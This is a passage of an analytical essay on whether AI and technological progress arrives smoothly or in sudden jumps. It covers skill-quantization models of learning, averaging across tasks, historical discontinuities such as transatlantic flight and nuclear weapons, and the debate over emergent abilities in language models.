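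This shows that the mechanism can work, but the problem was designed to suit it. The evidence from language models was weaker. Michaud and colleagues examined about 10 million tokens in the Pythia family of models, which had 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters outside the word-representation layers. For some tokens the loss dropped at one model size, but for most it fell at several. This fits the theory if most predictions draw on several skills, but it also fits gradual learning, which they acknowledged might be the simpler explanation. They also noted that apparent sudden drops could be noise, because they had only one model of each size.

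Later work has reduced the concern about noise. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tracked the loss on individual tokens as a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens. The loss on a typical token stayed level, fell over a limited stretch of training, then levelled off again. The same token's loss fell at about the same time in runs with different random starting points, and the fall had a similar shape for tokens learned early and late. Using only this shape and the distribution of learning times, they closely reproduced the slope of the average loss curve. The method also worked when they varied the amount of data or the size of the model, up to about 6 billion parameters. The study included more than 110 training runs.

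They then used the learning times to give more weight to text containing many tokens that the model was about to learn, and the loss on held-out text fell 11% faster. But the S-shaped curves that Wang and colleagues fitted can be steep or gentle, so a good fit shows only that a network learns each token mostly within a limited period, not that it learns skills all at once.

The averaging is easiest to see in synthetic tasks. In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) trained a network on 64 tasks that it learned abruptly at different times. The average loss took 22.6 times as much training to fall as the loss on the median task. They also built tasks that each required two skills. On one of these, the loss fell halfway when the network learned the first skill, paused, and fell the rest of the way when it learned the second.

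Even the loss on a single example could look smooth if the example depends on enough skills. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) separated changes in loss by the direction in which the network's parameters were moving. In a model learning to add three-digit numbers, ordinary loss curves revealed groups of examples that depended on the same digit position. The separated curves also revealed the skill of carrying a digit. This supports the idea that gradual improvement on one example can hide several breakthroughs, but it doesn't establish that all gradual improvement works that way.

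The assumption that skills are independent is probably wrong. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) criticizes the theory for largely ignoring how skills build on one another. Even unrelated skills can affect each other's timing. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on two unrelated tasks, one of which came up ten times as often as the other. The rarer task should have taken about ten times as long to learn, but it took only about twice as long, because the network made rapid progress on it after learning the more common one. Skills learned one after another like this arrive at more regular intervals than skills learned at random times, which makes the average even smoother.

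Skills that a network picks up in training are not innovations, since nobody invents them, but the theory is still relevant because it shows how performance on particular tasks can jump while the average does not. A smooth fall in average loss is compatible with the sudden appearance of a dangerous ability, so anyone worried about a particular ability needs to measure it specifically. All-or-nothing scoring can also make an ability seem to appear suddenly, even if the network learns it gradually.

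### Overlapping S-curves and gradual adoption

New methods rarely deliver their whole gain at once. Developers have to find good settings, write efficient software and build systems large enough to benefit. Progress with one method therefore often follows an S-curve, starting slowly, speeding up and then levelling off as the improvements run out. If another method is improving quickly by then, overall performance can keep rising steadily.

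Suppose a new design arrives every five years, and each eventually multiplies performance by ten. Each design's gain, measured on a log scale, follows a logistic curve, the standard S-curve. If the climb from 10% to 90% of that gain takes five years, the overall growth rate stays within about 20% of its average. With a ten-year climb, it stays within half a percent, and nobody could tell from the chart that progress came from separate designs. With a climb of two and a half years, it swings between a fifth of the average and slightly more than twice the average.

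However, this smoothness requires new designs to arrive at regular intervals. An S-curve spreads each design's gains over time, but growth still slows during a long gap between designs. If designs arrive at random, still once every five years on average, the standard deviation of the growth rate is 86% of its average when each S-curve takes five years to climb, and 61% when it takes ten.

Sometimes a new method replaces an old one instead of adding to it. The best available performance is then that of whichever method is ahead. The new method may start out worse. Early firearms, for example, were slower to fire and less accurate than crossbows. If the new method then improves gradually, the curve of best performance bends upward where the new method overtakes the old one, but doesn't jump.

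Slow adoption by users smooths the growth of economic output. Suppose a method doubles a company's output and a tenth of companies take it up each year. In the first year total output rises by 10%, although the best available method became twice as good immediately. Slow adoption therefore gives little reason to expect a smooth capability curve, which tracks only the best AI.

### When averaging fails

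Averaging across tasks produces a smooth curve only if no task has too much weight and innovations don't affect many tasks at once. The table uses the earlier index of 100 components, each doubling about once a year, and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Standard deviation of yearly gain, in doublings | Number of equal, independent components with the same variation |
|---|---|---|
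| Equal weights, independent innovations | 0.10 | 100 |
| One component has half the total weight | 0.50 | 4 |
| A tenth of each component's doublings come from innovations that double all 100 | 0.33 | 9 |
| Every innovation doubles 25 components | 0.50 | 4 |

If the components have unequal weights, the standard deviation is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, so one dominant component can cancel most of the benefit of having 99 others. If some innovations affect every component, the standard deviation is √(s + (1 − s)/N), where N is the number of components and s is the fraction of each component's doublings that come from those shared innovations. When s is a tenth, the standard deviation never falls below about 0.32, however many components there are. The last row also describes separate innovations that arrive in groups of 25, for example because they all needed the same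 new chip.

A dispute about business cycles has centred on unequal weights, in this case the sizes of firms. Gabaix (2011), in *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations*, considered an economy of a million equal firms, each with independent ups and downs of 12% a year. Total output would vary by only 0.012%, compared with an actual figure of around 1%. But large firms account for so much of the American economy that Gabaix calculated a variation of 0.63% from independent ups and downs of the same size, about what 360 equal firms would produce. Gabaix called this view "granular", meaning that the economy consists of a few big grains, the opposite of the word's meaning here.

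Gabaix estimated that events at the 100 largest firms explain about a third of the variation in American growth. Arata (2022), in *Is empirical granularity high enough to cause aggregate fluctuations?*, used data on firms in the G7 countries and found that such events largely cancel out, even where the usual mathematical conditions for averaging don't hold. Unequal weights weaken averaging, but we need data to know how much.

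If the sizes of innovations have a very heavy tail, their sum can remain lumpy however many there are. When sizes follow a power law with a tail exponent α below 1, the expected ratio of the total to the largest innovation approaches 1/(1 − α) as the number of innovations grows. At an α of 0.5, the total is on average only twice the largest innovation, whether there are a thousand innovations or a billion. At an α of 0.9, it is on average ten times the largest.

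In a long list, the expected number of items, besides the largest, that exceed a fraction x of the largest item's size is x^−α − 1. At an α of 0.5, an average of 0.4 other items are more than half as large as the largest, and nine are more than a hundredth as large. All the other items together average α/(1 − α) times the size of the largest, so the whole list averages 1/(1 − α) times its size. Lengthening the list adds many small items, but it also tends to produce a new largest item, so the average ratio of the total to the largest levels off.

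When α is between 1 and 2, random variation averages out slowly. With n innovations, it shrinks in proportion to n^−(1−1/α), the rate Gabaix derived for an economy of n firms, instead of the n^−1/2 that applies when tails are thin. Reducing the variation to a tenth takes a hundred times as many innovations when tails are thin, a thousand times as many at an α of 1.5, and a million times as many at 1.2, which was the very imprecise estimate for the NanoGPT speedrun.

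Gains in AI capability multiply, so the relevant size of an innovation is the logarithm of the factor by which it improves performance. This makes an α as low as 0.5 hard to believe except over a narrow range. If the smallest innovations improved performance by 1%, one innovation in ten would multiply it by at least 2.7, and one in a hundred by more than 10^43. If instead the factors themselves follow a power law, their logarithms have a thin tail, so averaging works normally whatever the exponent. Extremely heavy tails are more plausible for quantities that add up, such as profits, where one product can earn more than all the others combined.

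### How well general-purpose AI methods average out

The most important AI methods resemble Aghion and Howitt's innovations more than a step on one product's quality ladder. A better network design, optimizer or chip can help with translation, programming and mathematics at the same time. An index covering hundreds of tasks will average out luck on individual tasks, but not an improvement to all of them.

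The quantization model shows what such an improvement could look like. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) uses it to explain why a language model with a more expressive design also learns more efficiently from text. The design determines whether a network can perform certain synthetic tasks at all. Ordinary text involves a great many tasks, so the combined effect can be a better scaling curve rather than just a new ability.

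For the Pythia models, Michaud and colleagues measured a β of 0.083. At that value, a method that let a network of a given size hold ten times as many skills would cut the avoidable loss by 17%. If developers had been making their networks ten times larger every three years, the method would bring three years' progress at once. The scaling curve would be smooth before and after the change, but the capability curve would jump when the method was introduced, unless it came into use gradually.

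A smooth capability curve in AI therefore depends less on the number of tasks than on how often innovations arrive and how gradually they take effect. Routine improvements arrive often. The NanoGPT speedrun has about 80 records, which vary greatly in size. A random stream of innovations with the same mix of sizes would be about as smooth as one with 20 equal innovations, and its total gain over two years would typically differ from the average by 22%. Steady growth in computing power smooths the curve further. If it supplies half of the total gain, the relative variation falls by half.

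New designs are much rarer. If two innovations supplied most of the efficiency gain in language models between 2012 and 2023, as Gundlach and colleagues estimate, the 1/√n rule gives a variation of about 70% for an eleven-year period. The Transformer's advantage grew as computing budgets rose, but on a logarithmic scale about three-quarters of its estimated 2023 value was already available at 2017 budgets, so larger budgets spread out only a small part of the gain. Most of the smoothing would have had to come from the time developers took to adopt the design and learn to use it well. A future design could spread faster if developers already have the computing power and software it needs.

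## How small improvements can produce a sudden jump

A record can jump without a large innovation. A technology can improve in small steps for years without affecting the record because it doesn't yet meet some minimum requirement for setting one. When one more small step takes it past that minimum, the record reflects all the earlier improvements at once. AI tests can have similar thresholds, but the mechanism is easiest to see in the history of transport.

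### Crossing the Atlantic

For about 80 years, passenger liners held the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing and gradually improved it. Aeroplane speeds were rising much faster, but the first aeroplanes flew only hundreds of feet, and a non-stop crossing required a range of about 1,600 miles. In June 1919, John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the crossing in a modified bomber. They took about 16 hours and averaged 106 knots, around four times the liners' record. AI Impacts calculates that this jump was equal to 351 years of progress at the earlier rate.

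Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, points out that the Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could reach about 30 miles an hour, or 26 knots, which was the record average speed for a liner in 1909. If it had been able to cross the ocean at that speed, it would have been only six years ahead of the ships. Even this overstates the aeroplane's lead, because it compares a top speed with an average over a whole voyage. Going from 26 to 106 knots in 16 years requires growth of about 9% a year, which could come entirely from small improvements. The aeroplane was a major innovation, but it arrived 16 years before the jump.

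The wait made the jump larger because aeroplanes were improving faster than liners. The 351-year figure implies that liners had been gaining a little over a fifth of a knot a year. At 106 knots, a 9% annual improvement in aeroplane speed adds more than nine knots a year, so by 1919 each further year of waiting added about 40 years to the jump. The First World War may have lengthened the wait, since the *Daily Mail* suspended its prize for the crossing until the war ended.

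More generally, suppose the logarithm of the old technology's performance grows by h a year and that of the new one by g. If the new technology meets the minimum requirement w years after it has drawn level with the old one, the jump is w × (g/h − 1) years of progress at the old rate. With h at 0.02, g at 0.10 and w at 10, the record more than doubles at once, a jump of 40 years. If the new technology meets the requirement before it draws level, the record starts to grow faster without a jump.

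Jet-powered cars are an example of such a bend. In *What's up with nuclear weapons?* (2015), Grace observes that the first jet cars to beat piston-engine cars were not much faster. Even a small improvement is enough to set a land speed record, so jet cars could take the lead as soon as they were slightly better. Around that time, the rate at which the record increased went from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour per year.

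The threshold also makes it hard to tell how large the last improvement was. If engineers extend an aeroplane's range by 1% at a time, the step that takes it past 1,600 miles is no more impressive than the one before, but it looks like a fourfold improvement on a chart of crossing speeds.

Missiles had an even bigger effect on the speed record for sending a weapon across the Atlantic. Until 1957 the fastest way was by ship or aircraft, and the record in AI Impacts' data was 288 knots, set by an airliner in 1945. The Soviet R-7, the first intercontinental ballistic missile, probably averaged about 10,000 knots. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* puts the jump at about 500 years of progress at the earlier rate.

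A slow ballistic missile could not have made the crossing. It coasts for most of its flight, like a thrown stone, so its range depends on its speed. If we ignore air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, the greatest range is v²/a for a launch at 45 degrees, where v is the launch speed and a is the acceleration due to gravity. To travel 1,600 miles, the missile has to start at about 5 kilometres a second, which gives it a horizontal speed of roughly 7,000 knots. Keeping the jump below a hundred years would have required a speed of less than 2,314 knots, and the missile would then have landed within 300 kilometres.

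Rockets could have improved very gradually and still caused this jump in the speed of weapons delivery, provided that they improved faster than aeroplanes and that aeroplanes were still much slower than 7,000 knots when rockets first had the range. Grace argues that someone who followed both trends could have predicted the jump.

The telegraph had a threshold too. It already worked on land, but a transatlantic cable couldn't carry any messages until it reached the other side. When engineers completed the first one in 1858, the speed of sending a short message across the Atlantic jumped by the equivalent of 2,085 years of progress at the previous rate. The cable took 16 hours to transmit 98 words, so a ship would still have been faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words.

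### Why nuclear weapons were different

Nuclear weapons are a common example of a technological jump, but they didn't come from decades of small improvements that nobody could use. Over about a thousand years, the best explosives had gone from roughly half the power of TNT, by weight, to twice its power. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki in 1945 was about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by the same measure. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that the jump equaled about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, or more than 3,000 under other assumptions about the earlier trend.

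Nuclear weapons were a sudden jump over chemical explosives mainly because they used a new physical effect. Chemical explosives release energy by rearranging atoms, whereas nuclear weapons release it from atomic nuclei, which store vastly more. In a table that Grace compiled, the most energy-dense chemical fuel is compressed hydrogen, at 142 megajoules per kilogram. The least energy-dense nuclear fuel is tritium, at more than 580,000, and the table lists nothing in between.

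A nuclear chain reaction also has a threshold, the critical mass, which is the minimum amount of material it needs. Grace suggested that this ruled out weak early bombs that engineers could have improved gradually. A reader objected that a bomb made with lower-grade plutonium can "fizzle" and release much less energy, and that the United States later built a weapon with a yield of only about 10 tons of TNT. Another reader replied that even this weapon was powerful for its weight, and that it mattered whether a weak bomb would have been any easier to build in the 1940s, which neither reader settled.

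*AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015), published a month earlier, gives the critical mass a much smaller role, and its argument is more convincing. Physicists discovered fission in 1938, less than seven years before the first nuclear explosion. Even if bombs had become more powerful gradually over those years, explosives would have advanced each year by about a thousand years' worth of earlier progress. The critical mass might explain why the gain came in one step instead of several, but it can't explain why the gain was so large.

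The idea of critical mass has also caused some confusion about AI. Yudkowsky has compared self-improving AI to a pile of nuclear fuel that does almost nothing until it reaches critical mass and then reacts extremely fast. Grace points out that this comparison is about what happens inside a single pile. The historical jump in explosives is a separate matter and gives little reason to expect a similar jump in AI.

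The discovery of fission also coincided with a surge in spending. The United States spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars on the Manhattan Project, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. Grace thinks the discovery probably came just before the largest war in history by coincidence, although the weapons' enormous potential helps explain why the government was willing to pay so much.

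Nuclear weapons may not have brought a sudden jump in explosive power per dollar. AI Impacts estimates that an additional nuclear bomb in 1946 cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars, compared with roughly $10,500 for a ton of TNT. The comparison is unfair to nuclear weapons, because the TNT price excludes the rest of a conventional bomb, but it doesn't suggest a dramatic saving. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests a possible reason: people search hard for improvements on the measures they care about most and usually find plenty of small ones, which may make progress on those measures smoother.

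### A search for jumps in 38 trends

These cases come from a study of technological history that AI Impacts ran between 2015 and 2020, with Grace as one of the main authors. The researchers gathered about 90 suggestions of abrupt progress. They asked on Facebook and Quora, searched for images of abrupt graphs, and offered rewards of $50 to $500, according to Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*. They then picked measures that seemed likely to contain a jump and had usable records, and ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas.

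For each new record, the researchers decided what the trend had been and calculated how many years ahead of it the new record was. They assumed a straight line or an exponential curve unless the data clearly had another shape, and reconsidered the choice as new records came in. For example, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* reports that the record rose by 0.41 kelvin a year until 1986, when it reached 35 kelvin. A new material raised it to 93 kelvin in 1987. That gain of 58 kelvin equals about 141 years of progress at the earlier rate. Since only one year had passed, the new record was about 140 years ahead of the trend.

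They found 88 jumps of ten years or more, of which 39 were at least a hundred years. But some of the earlier trends were so noisy or sparse that a surprising point meant little. A researcher therefore judged whether each jump was "robust", meaning that it clearly departed from an established trend. Only 20 were, including 14 of at least a hundred years. Because one event can affect several trends, those 14 came from ten events:

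| Event | Measure | Jump in years | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | Over 1,000 | First of five record-breaking pyramids in about a century |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | A cable finally spanned the ocean |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 | Iron construction and an ambitious designer |
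| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | New funding after the first cable failed |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | Germany wanted to shell Paris from 75 miles away |
| Non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Crossing speed | 351 | Aeroplanes gained enough range |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 | A new theory allowed a thinner deck |
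| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | About 7,000 | A new source of energy |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 | Rockets gained enough range |
| Ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 | A new class of materials |

Four of the ten events involve crossing the Atlantic, where a new method has to span the whole ocean before it counts. This supports the threshold explanation, but the four cases come from three closely related measures, so they aren't independent evidence that thresholds are common.

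Small improvements may also accumulate unseen until someone wants to build what they make possible, as perhaps happened with the *Great Eastern* and the Paris Gun. The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel built the *Great Eastern* several times larger than earlier ships, and it lost money for years. The Paris Gun fired a small payload inaccurately and wore out its barrels, but it was meant to frighten the people of Paris. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time before anyone thought it worth building. If so, the record jumped because what people wanted changed, and the technology may have been improving steadily beforehand.

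Large robust jumps supplied an average of 14% of the progress in a trend, and 38% in trends that had at least one. Most progress happened in other ways, even in records the researchers had chosen because they might contain jumps. Large robust jumps made up 1.4% of new data points and occurred at a rate of about 0.1% a year in the average trend.

Jumps of all kinds were much more common in features of products, such as the size of a ship or the height of a building, than in other trends. The 16 product trends had an average of 4.6 jumps each, while the other 22 had 0.7. This fits the idea that measures people care less about are jumpier, since a bigger ship isn't necessarily a better one. But product features are also easier to measure, which makes jumps in them easier to find.

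Many famous advances caused no jump of ten years on the measures that AI Impacts used. Penicillin caused no such jump in the trend for American syphilis deaths, which were already falling. AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet image-labelling contest in 2012, didn't cause one either. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* reports that it mislabelled 16.4% of images, when every team in the previous two years had mislabelled at least 25%. Two years of earlier results are a very short trend, so this is weak evidence that AlexNet was ordinary. The record for chess programs is longer, and their best rating rose so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that a point just four years ahead of the trend in 2008 stands out.

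### When progress changes pace

Some innovations mainly changed the rate of growth. Book production in Western Europe doubled every 104 years before the printing press and every 43 years soon afterwards. AI Impacts also calculated a jump at about that time, but the jump is less clear than the faster growth because the data had only one entry every 50 or 100 years and neighbouring periods had jumps of similar size.

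Superconductors had both a robust jump and a change in pace. In 1986 physicists discovered the first of a new class of ceramic superconductors, which worked at a temperature close to what theorists thought was the limit. Later materials in the class produced the 140-year jump and took the record above 130 kelvin within seven years. The class was a major discovery, but its first member was only modestly better than earlier superconductors.

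Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one fairly sharp change in the rate of progress, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump. Grace infers that a jump may be a warning of further fast progress, but calls this a quick observation that needs checking. Some of the overlap could come from sparse records, which make a steeper slope look like a jump. Fast progress also doesn't always last. After the pyramids, people built nothing taller for nearly four thousand years, and it took about 40 years for a ship to exceed the *Great Eastern* on many measures.

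### The same ship, 400 years early or 11

The *Great Eastern* had about six times the tonnage of the largest warship the Royal Navy had built by then. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) uses naval ships as a stand-in for all ships and, assuming exponential growth, finds a jump equal to 416 years of growth at the earlier rate in tonnage and 407 years in weight. The tonnage jump implies that ships' tonnage had been growing by a little over 0.4% a year.

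But a hyperbola, which removes the jumps from the naval record, fits tonnage better. If we plot one divided by the cube of tonnage, the points lie roughly on a straight line that reaches zero in about 1869, when the predicted tonnage becomes infinite. A ship launched in 1858 can therefore be at most 11 years ahead of this trend, however big it is. Measured against a hyperbolic trend, the *Great Eastern*'s 400-year jump shrinks to 11 years by tonnage or 13 by weight.

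The hyperbola fits the earlier ships well, but it would have been a terrible forecast for the 1870s. AI Impacts knows of no reason for ship size to grow hyperbolically, and considers exponential growth much more common in technology. But anyone who expects a research feedback loop to speed up AI progress has a reason to expect a similar curve. A gain that this forecaster considers on schedule could seem decades early to someone who extends a straight line.

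In *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere measured how long other ships took to catch up with *Great Eastern*, instead of fitting a curve. Sempere found that no passenger ship was longer for 41 years, until 1899. This method requires hindsight, and Sempere applied it to length instead of tonnage, but it doesn't depend on the shape of the earlier trend.

Sempere also looked at the record time for travelling around the world. The cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961 was one year ahead of the trend if progress is measured in hours saved, and 27.5 years ahead if it is measured in halvings of the time. When an aeroplane first took the record, in 1931, it was 11 years ahead by the first measure and 40.5 by the second. Hours saved is a poor measure over the long run, because a straight-line trend eventually falls below zero hours.

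### How common jumps are

AI Impacts found a large robust jump in 32% of its trends. It treats its rates as loose upper bounds for technology in general, because its researchers set out to find jumps and its cases are, it says, probably heavily skewed towards them. However, some of the records covered only short periods, so those trends may contain jumps that the study missed.

Sempere tried to get a fairer sample in *a prior for technological discontinuities* by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors probably weren't thinking about jumps. Mostly from reading the Wikipedia articles, Sempere judged that 19 had a jump, 13 might have had one and 18 probably didn't. Twelve of the 50, or 24%, had a jump that Sempere considered big. If a third of those met AI Impacts' stricter standard, the rate would be 8%, but Sempere thought that standard excluded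 too much, including the fall in book prices after the printing press.

Both figures are below 32%, as expected from a less selective sample, but Sempere's yearly rate is higher. Among technologies with a big jump, the first such jump came an average of 88 years after 1750 or the start of the technology, whichever was later. Sempere converted this into a chance of about 1% a year, compared with 0.2% in the AI Impacts trends that had a large robust jump. Much of the difference comes from the choice of starting date. When Sempere counted from the first mention of each technology, even in antiquity, the rate fell to about 0.1%.

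A researcher from the AI Impacts study replied that the group had investigated eight of Sempere's 50 technologies and found jumps in three, all large and robust. If the same proportion held for Sempere's 12 big jumps, four or five would hold up under investigation, close to Sempere's guess of four. The researcher also pointed out that a broad field such as robotics contains many separate trends, so a jump somewhere in the field is more likely than a jump in any one trend. Sempere then divided the sample into broad and narrow fields and found big jumps in 24% of each, which doesn't support the objection, though the sample is small.

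A more serious problem is that Sempere's "discontinuities" include fast but gradual progress. Sempere counted radar because its overall progress was so quick, even though it improved through several versions during the Second World War. Sempere also counted the MOSFET, the type of transistor that made integrated circuits practical, while accepting that it was worse than the existing type in its first years. Radar's progress may have been continuous and fast, and the MOSFET looks more like a change of slope than a jump. So 24% is probably too high an estimate of how often technologies jump.

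One reader thought the distinction between continuous and discontinuous progress was almost useless, because almost anything can look continuous with enough hindsight and enough variables. The reader added that such continuity would not have helped the Aztecs when large European ships arrived. The reader is right that a smooth curve is a warning only to people who know about it and understand its importance. But the curve's shape still matters, because someone who follows the right measure can use it to make a forecast.

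### What jumps reveal about innovation size and speed

The AI Impacts study counts jumps in records, and a record can jump without a large innovation. The second telegraph cable, for instance, came eight years after the first, and most of the delay was due to a lack of funding. The 14% figure therefore doesn't measure the share of progress that came from the largest innovations. Measuring that share would require a list of the small steps as well, and Grace leaves the distribution of step sizes to future research.

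Jumps are also a poor guide to speed, because the study measures them against the earlier pace. Explosives had been improving by about 0.14% a year, so a gain of only 1.4% would have been a ten-year jump. A fast-moving field can make a very large gain in a single step that the study wouldn't count as a jump.

A reader of *a prior for technological discontinuities* imagined a secret government project that had spent $1 trillion on AI when the largest projects cost about $100 million. The computing power used for AI was growing so quickly that this ten-thousandfold increase would have put the project slightly less than four years ahead of the trend. By contrast, the record for the tallest structure grew slowly but has some of the largest jumps in the AI Impacts study. It rose by no more than a fifth in the more than four thousand years between the Great Pyramid and the Eiffel Tower.

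## How the choice of measure creates or hides jumps in AI progress

Suppose a task has 100 steps and a mistake at any step ruins the result. An AI system that gets each step right 95% of the time, independently of the others, completes the task 0.6% of the time. At 99% reliability per step it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 90% of the time. A chart of reliability per step would show this improvement as a rise of about five percentage points, while a chart of completed tasks would show an almost useless system becoming a fairly dependable one.

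Part of the contrast comes from the units, since going from 95% to 99.9% means a fiftyfold drop in mistakes. If the error rate per step is a small number ε, the chance of completing n steps is about e^(−nε). Raising that chance from 10% to 90% takes a 22-fold cut in the error rate, or about four and a half halvings, whatever the length of the task, so the rise comes later for longer tasks but is no steeper. If errors halve once a year, the rise takes four and a half years, and few people would call it a jump. If they halve every month, it takes less than five months, and someone who tests the system twice a year could easily miss the intermediate success rates.

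### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and collected dozens of examples. On a test of simple arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. On a test of word meanings in context, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers suspected that the model's design was at fault. Google's PaLM, which had a similar design and 540 billion parameters, later beat chance.

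These curves plot performance against model size, not time. An ability that emerges with scale causes a sudden jump only if developers move through the critical range of sizes quickly. If models at the top of that range require ten times as much training computation as those at the bottom, and developers increase their training computation fivefold a year, crossing the range takes about 17 months.

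In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps came mostly from researchers' choice of measure. They assumed that the loss per token falls smoothly as a power law, (N/c)^α, where N is the number of parameters, c is a constant and α is negative. The chance of getting one token right is then e^(−loss). If only a perfect answer counts, the chance of success on an answer of L tokens is the chance for one token raised to the power L. As the loss halves from 1 to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the share of perfect five-token answers rises from 0.7% to 8%, 29% and 54%. The average number of wrong tokens falls much more evenly, from 3.2 to 2.0, 1.1 and 0.6.

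Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they kept the same answers but counted how many digits were wrong, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they kept all-or-nothing scoring but used many more questions, even the small models scored above chance. Short tests can hide such weak abilities. For example, a model with a true success rate of 0.6% has a 55% chance of getting every question wrong on a 100-question test. The choice of models also mattered, because the GPT-3 models available to them had 0.35, 1.3, 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, which left performance unmeasured across the 26-fold gap between the largest two.

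"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examines BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of the abilities that others had labelled emergent appeared under one of two measures, which gave credit only for an exact match or for ranking the right option first. This suggests that the choice of measure can create apparent jumps, but the figure would be more informative alongside the share of all BIG-Bench results scored in those two ways. The paper's experiment with LaMDA is stronger evidence. On tasks where the model's multiple-choice score had jumped, a measure based on the probability it gave to each option improved gradually.

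Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated the argument. They warned that exact-match scoring could disguise many small improvements as emergence, and on six BIG-Bench tasks they found that the loss improved in small models whose scores were still near chance. But they considered the lack of partial credit an incomplete explanation at best, because abilities also emerged on many classification tasks. They also couldn't predict from the loss the model size at which scores would rise sharply.

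### Sudden changes on continuous measures

Some sudden changes remain when researchers use continuous measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed models through training on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and on a second exam, C-Eval. The probability that a model gave to the correct option, like its exam score, started to improve only after its general loss had fallen below a certain point, though this is a bend in the curve rather than a jump.

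In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small networks to add numbers, then tested them on longer numbers than those in training. Networks of the same size differed only in their random starting point and the order of their training data. At many sizes, the results fell into two clusters, depending on whether the networks had learned a general method. Both clusters also appeared on a continuous measure of error. The share of successful networks rose gradually with size, but anyone who trained only one network at each size, as developers usually do, could see a sudden jump when one happened to succeed.

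They found a similar split in language models. They took a model with half a billion parameters, reset its last layers to random values and retrained 80 copies on news articles mixed with exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the text, some copies scored near zero on MMLU because they never learned to answer in the right format, and the rest scored at or above chance, about 25%. At 5% nearly all the copies failed to learn the format, and above 20% they all learned it, so the jump was real but it was in the ability to follow a test's format.

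In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that models can learn abruptly within a single training run, and identified a likely cause. They used ten training runs at each of five model sizes, up to 410 million parameters. On tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the right token stayed very low, then rose sharply between two saved versions of the model, typically 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. The timing varied at random, though larger models tended to learn sooner. At the same moment, the model's attention heads, the parts that select which earlier words to use, settled into a new pattern. Copying the new patterns of 16 heads into the earlier version gave it most of the new ability.

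*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps and not others. That is fair, but the jumps it doesn't explain are in single skills, and researchers have mostly shown them in small models. They don't imply a jump in the best AI's average ability, for the same reason that a network's average loss can fall smoothly while it learns many skills abruptly.

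New ways of using a model can also cause jumps. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that models improved sharply at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. It also says that researchers still disagree about how predictable such leaps are.

### When completed tasks matter more than steps

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps on a pass-or-fail measure but improves gradually on a finer one. Either way, the pass-or-fail measure may be closer to what people care about. A customer wants a program that works, and a long cyberattack that fails at the last step may achieve nothing.

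The value of a gain in reliability depends on the consequences of failure. Suppose that failed attempts at the 100-step task waste only computing time and that success is easy to recognize. A system with 95% reliability per step needs 169 attempts on average, one with 99% needs fewer than three, and one with 99.9% needs 1.1. Most of the reduction in attempts comes from the improvement from 95% to 99%. But if only one attempt is possible, the improvement from 99% to 99.9% may matter more, because it cuts the risk of failure from 63% to 10%.

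Checking the work along the way can remove most of the jump. Suppose somebody checks a 100-step task every ten steps and makes the system redo any faulty block. If each step is 95% reliable, a block is correct about 60% of the time, so the task takes about 167 steps on average, compared with 17,000 if nobody checks until the end. Raising reliability to 99% then saves only a third of the work. Smooth progress in reliability is therefore most likely to have sudden effects on long tasks whose mistakes stay hidden until the end.

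Real systems don't make mistakes independently. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave language models a list of words, each with a number, and asked them to keep a running total as new words came in. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge. Most models were almost perfect on the first word. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best in a group of models with up to 32 billion parameters was giving the wrong total more than half the time within 15 turns. Models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Larger models had the same problem, but models trained to reason before answering did not.

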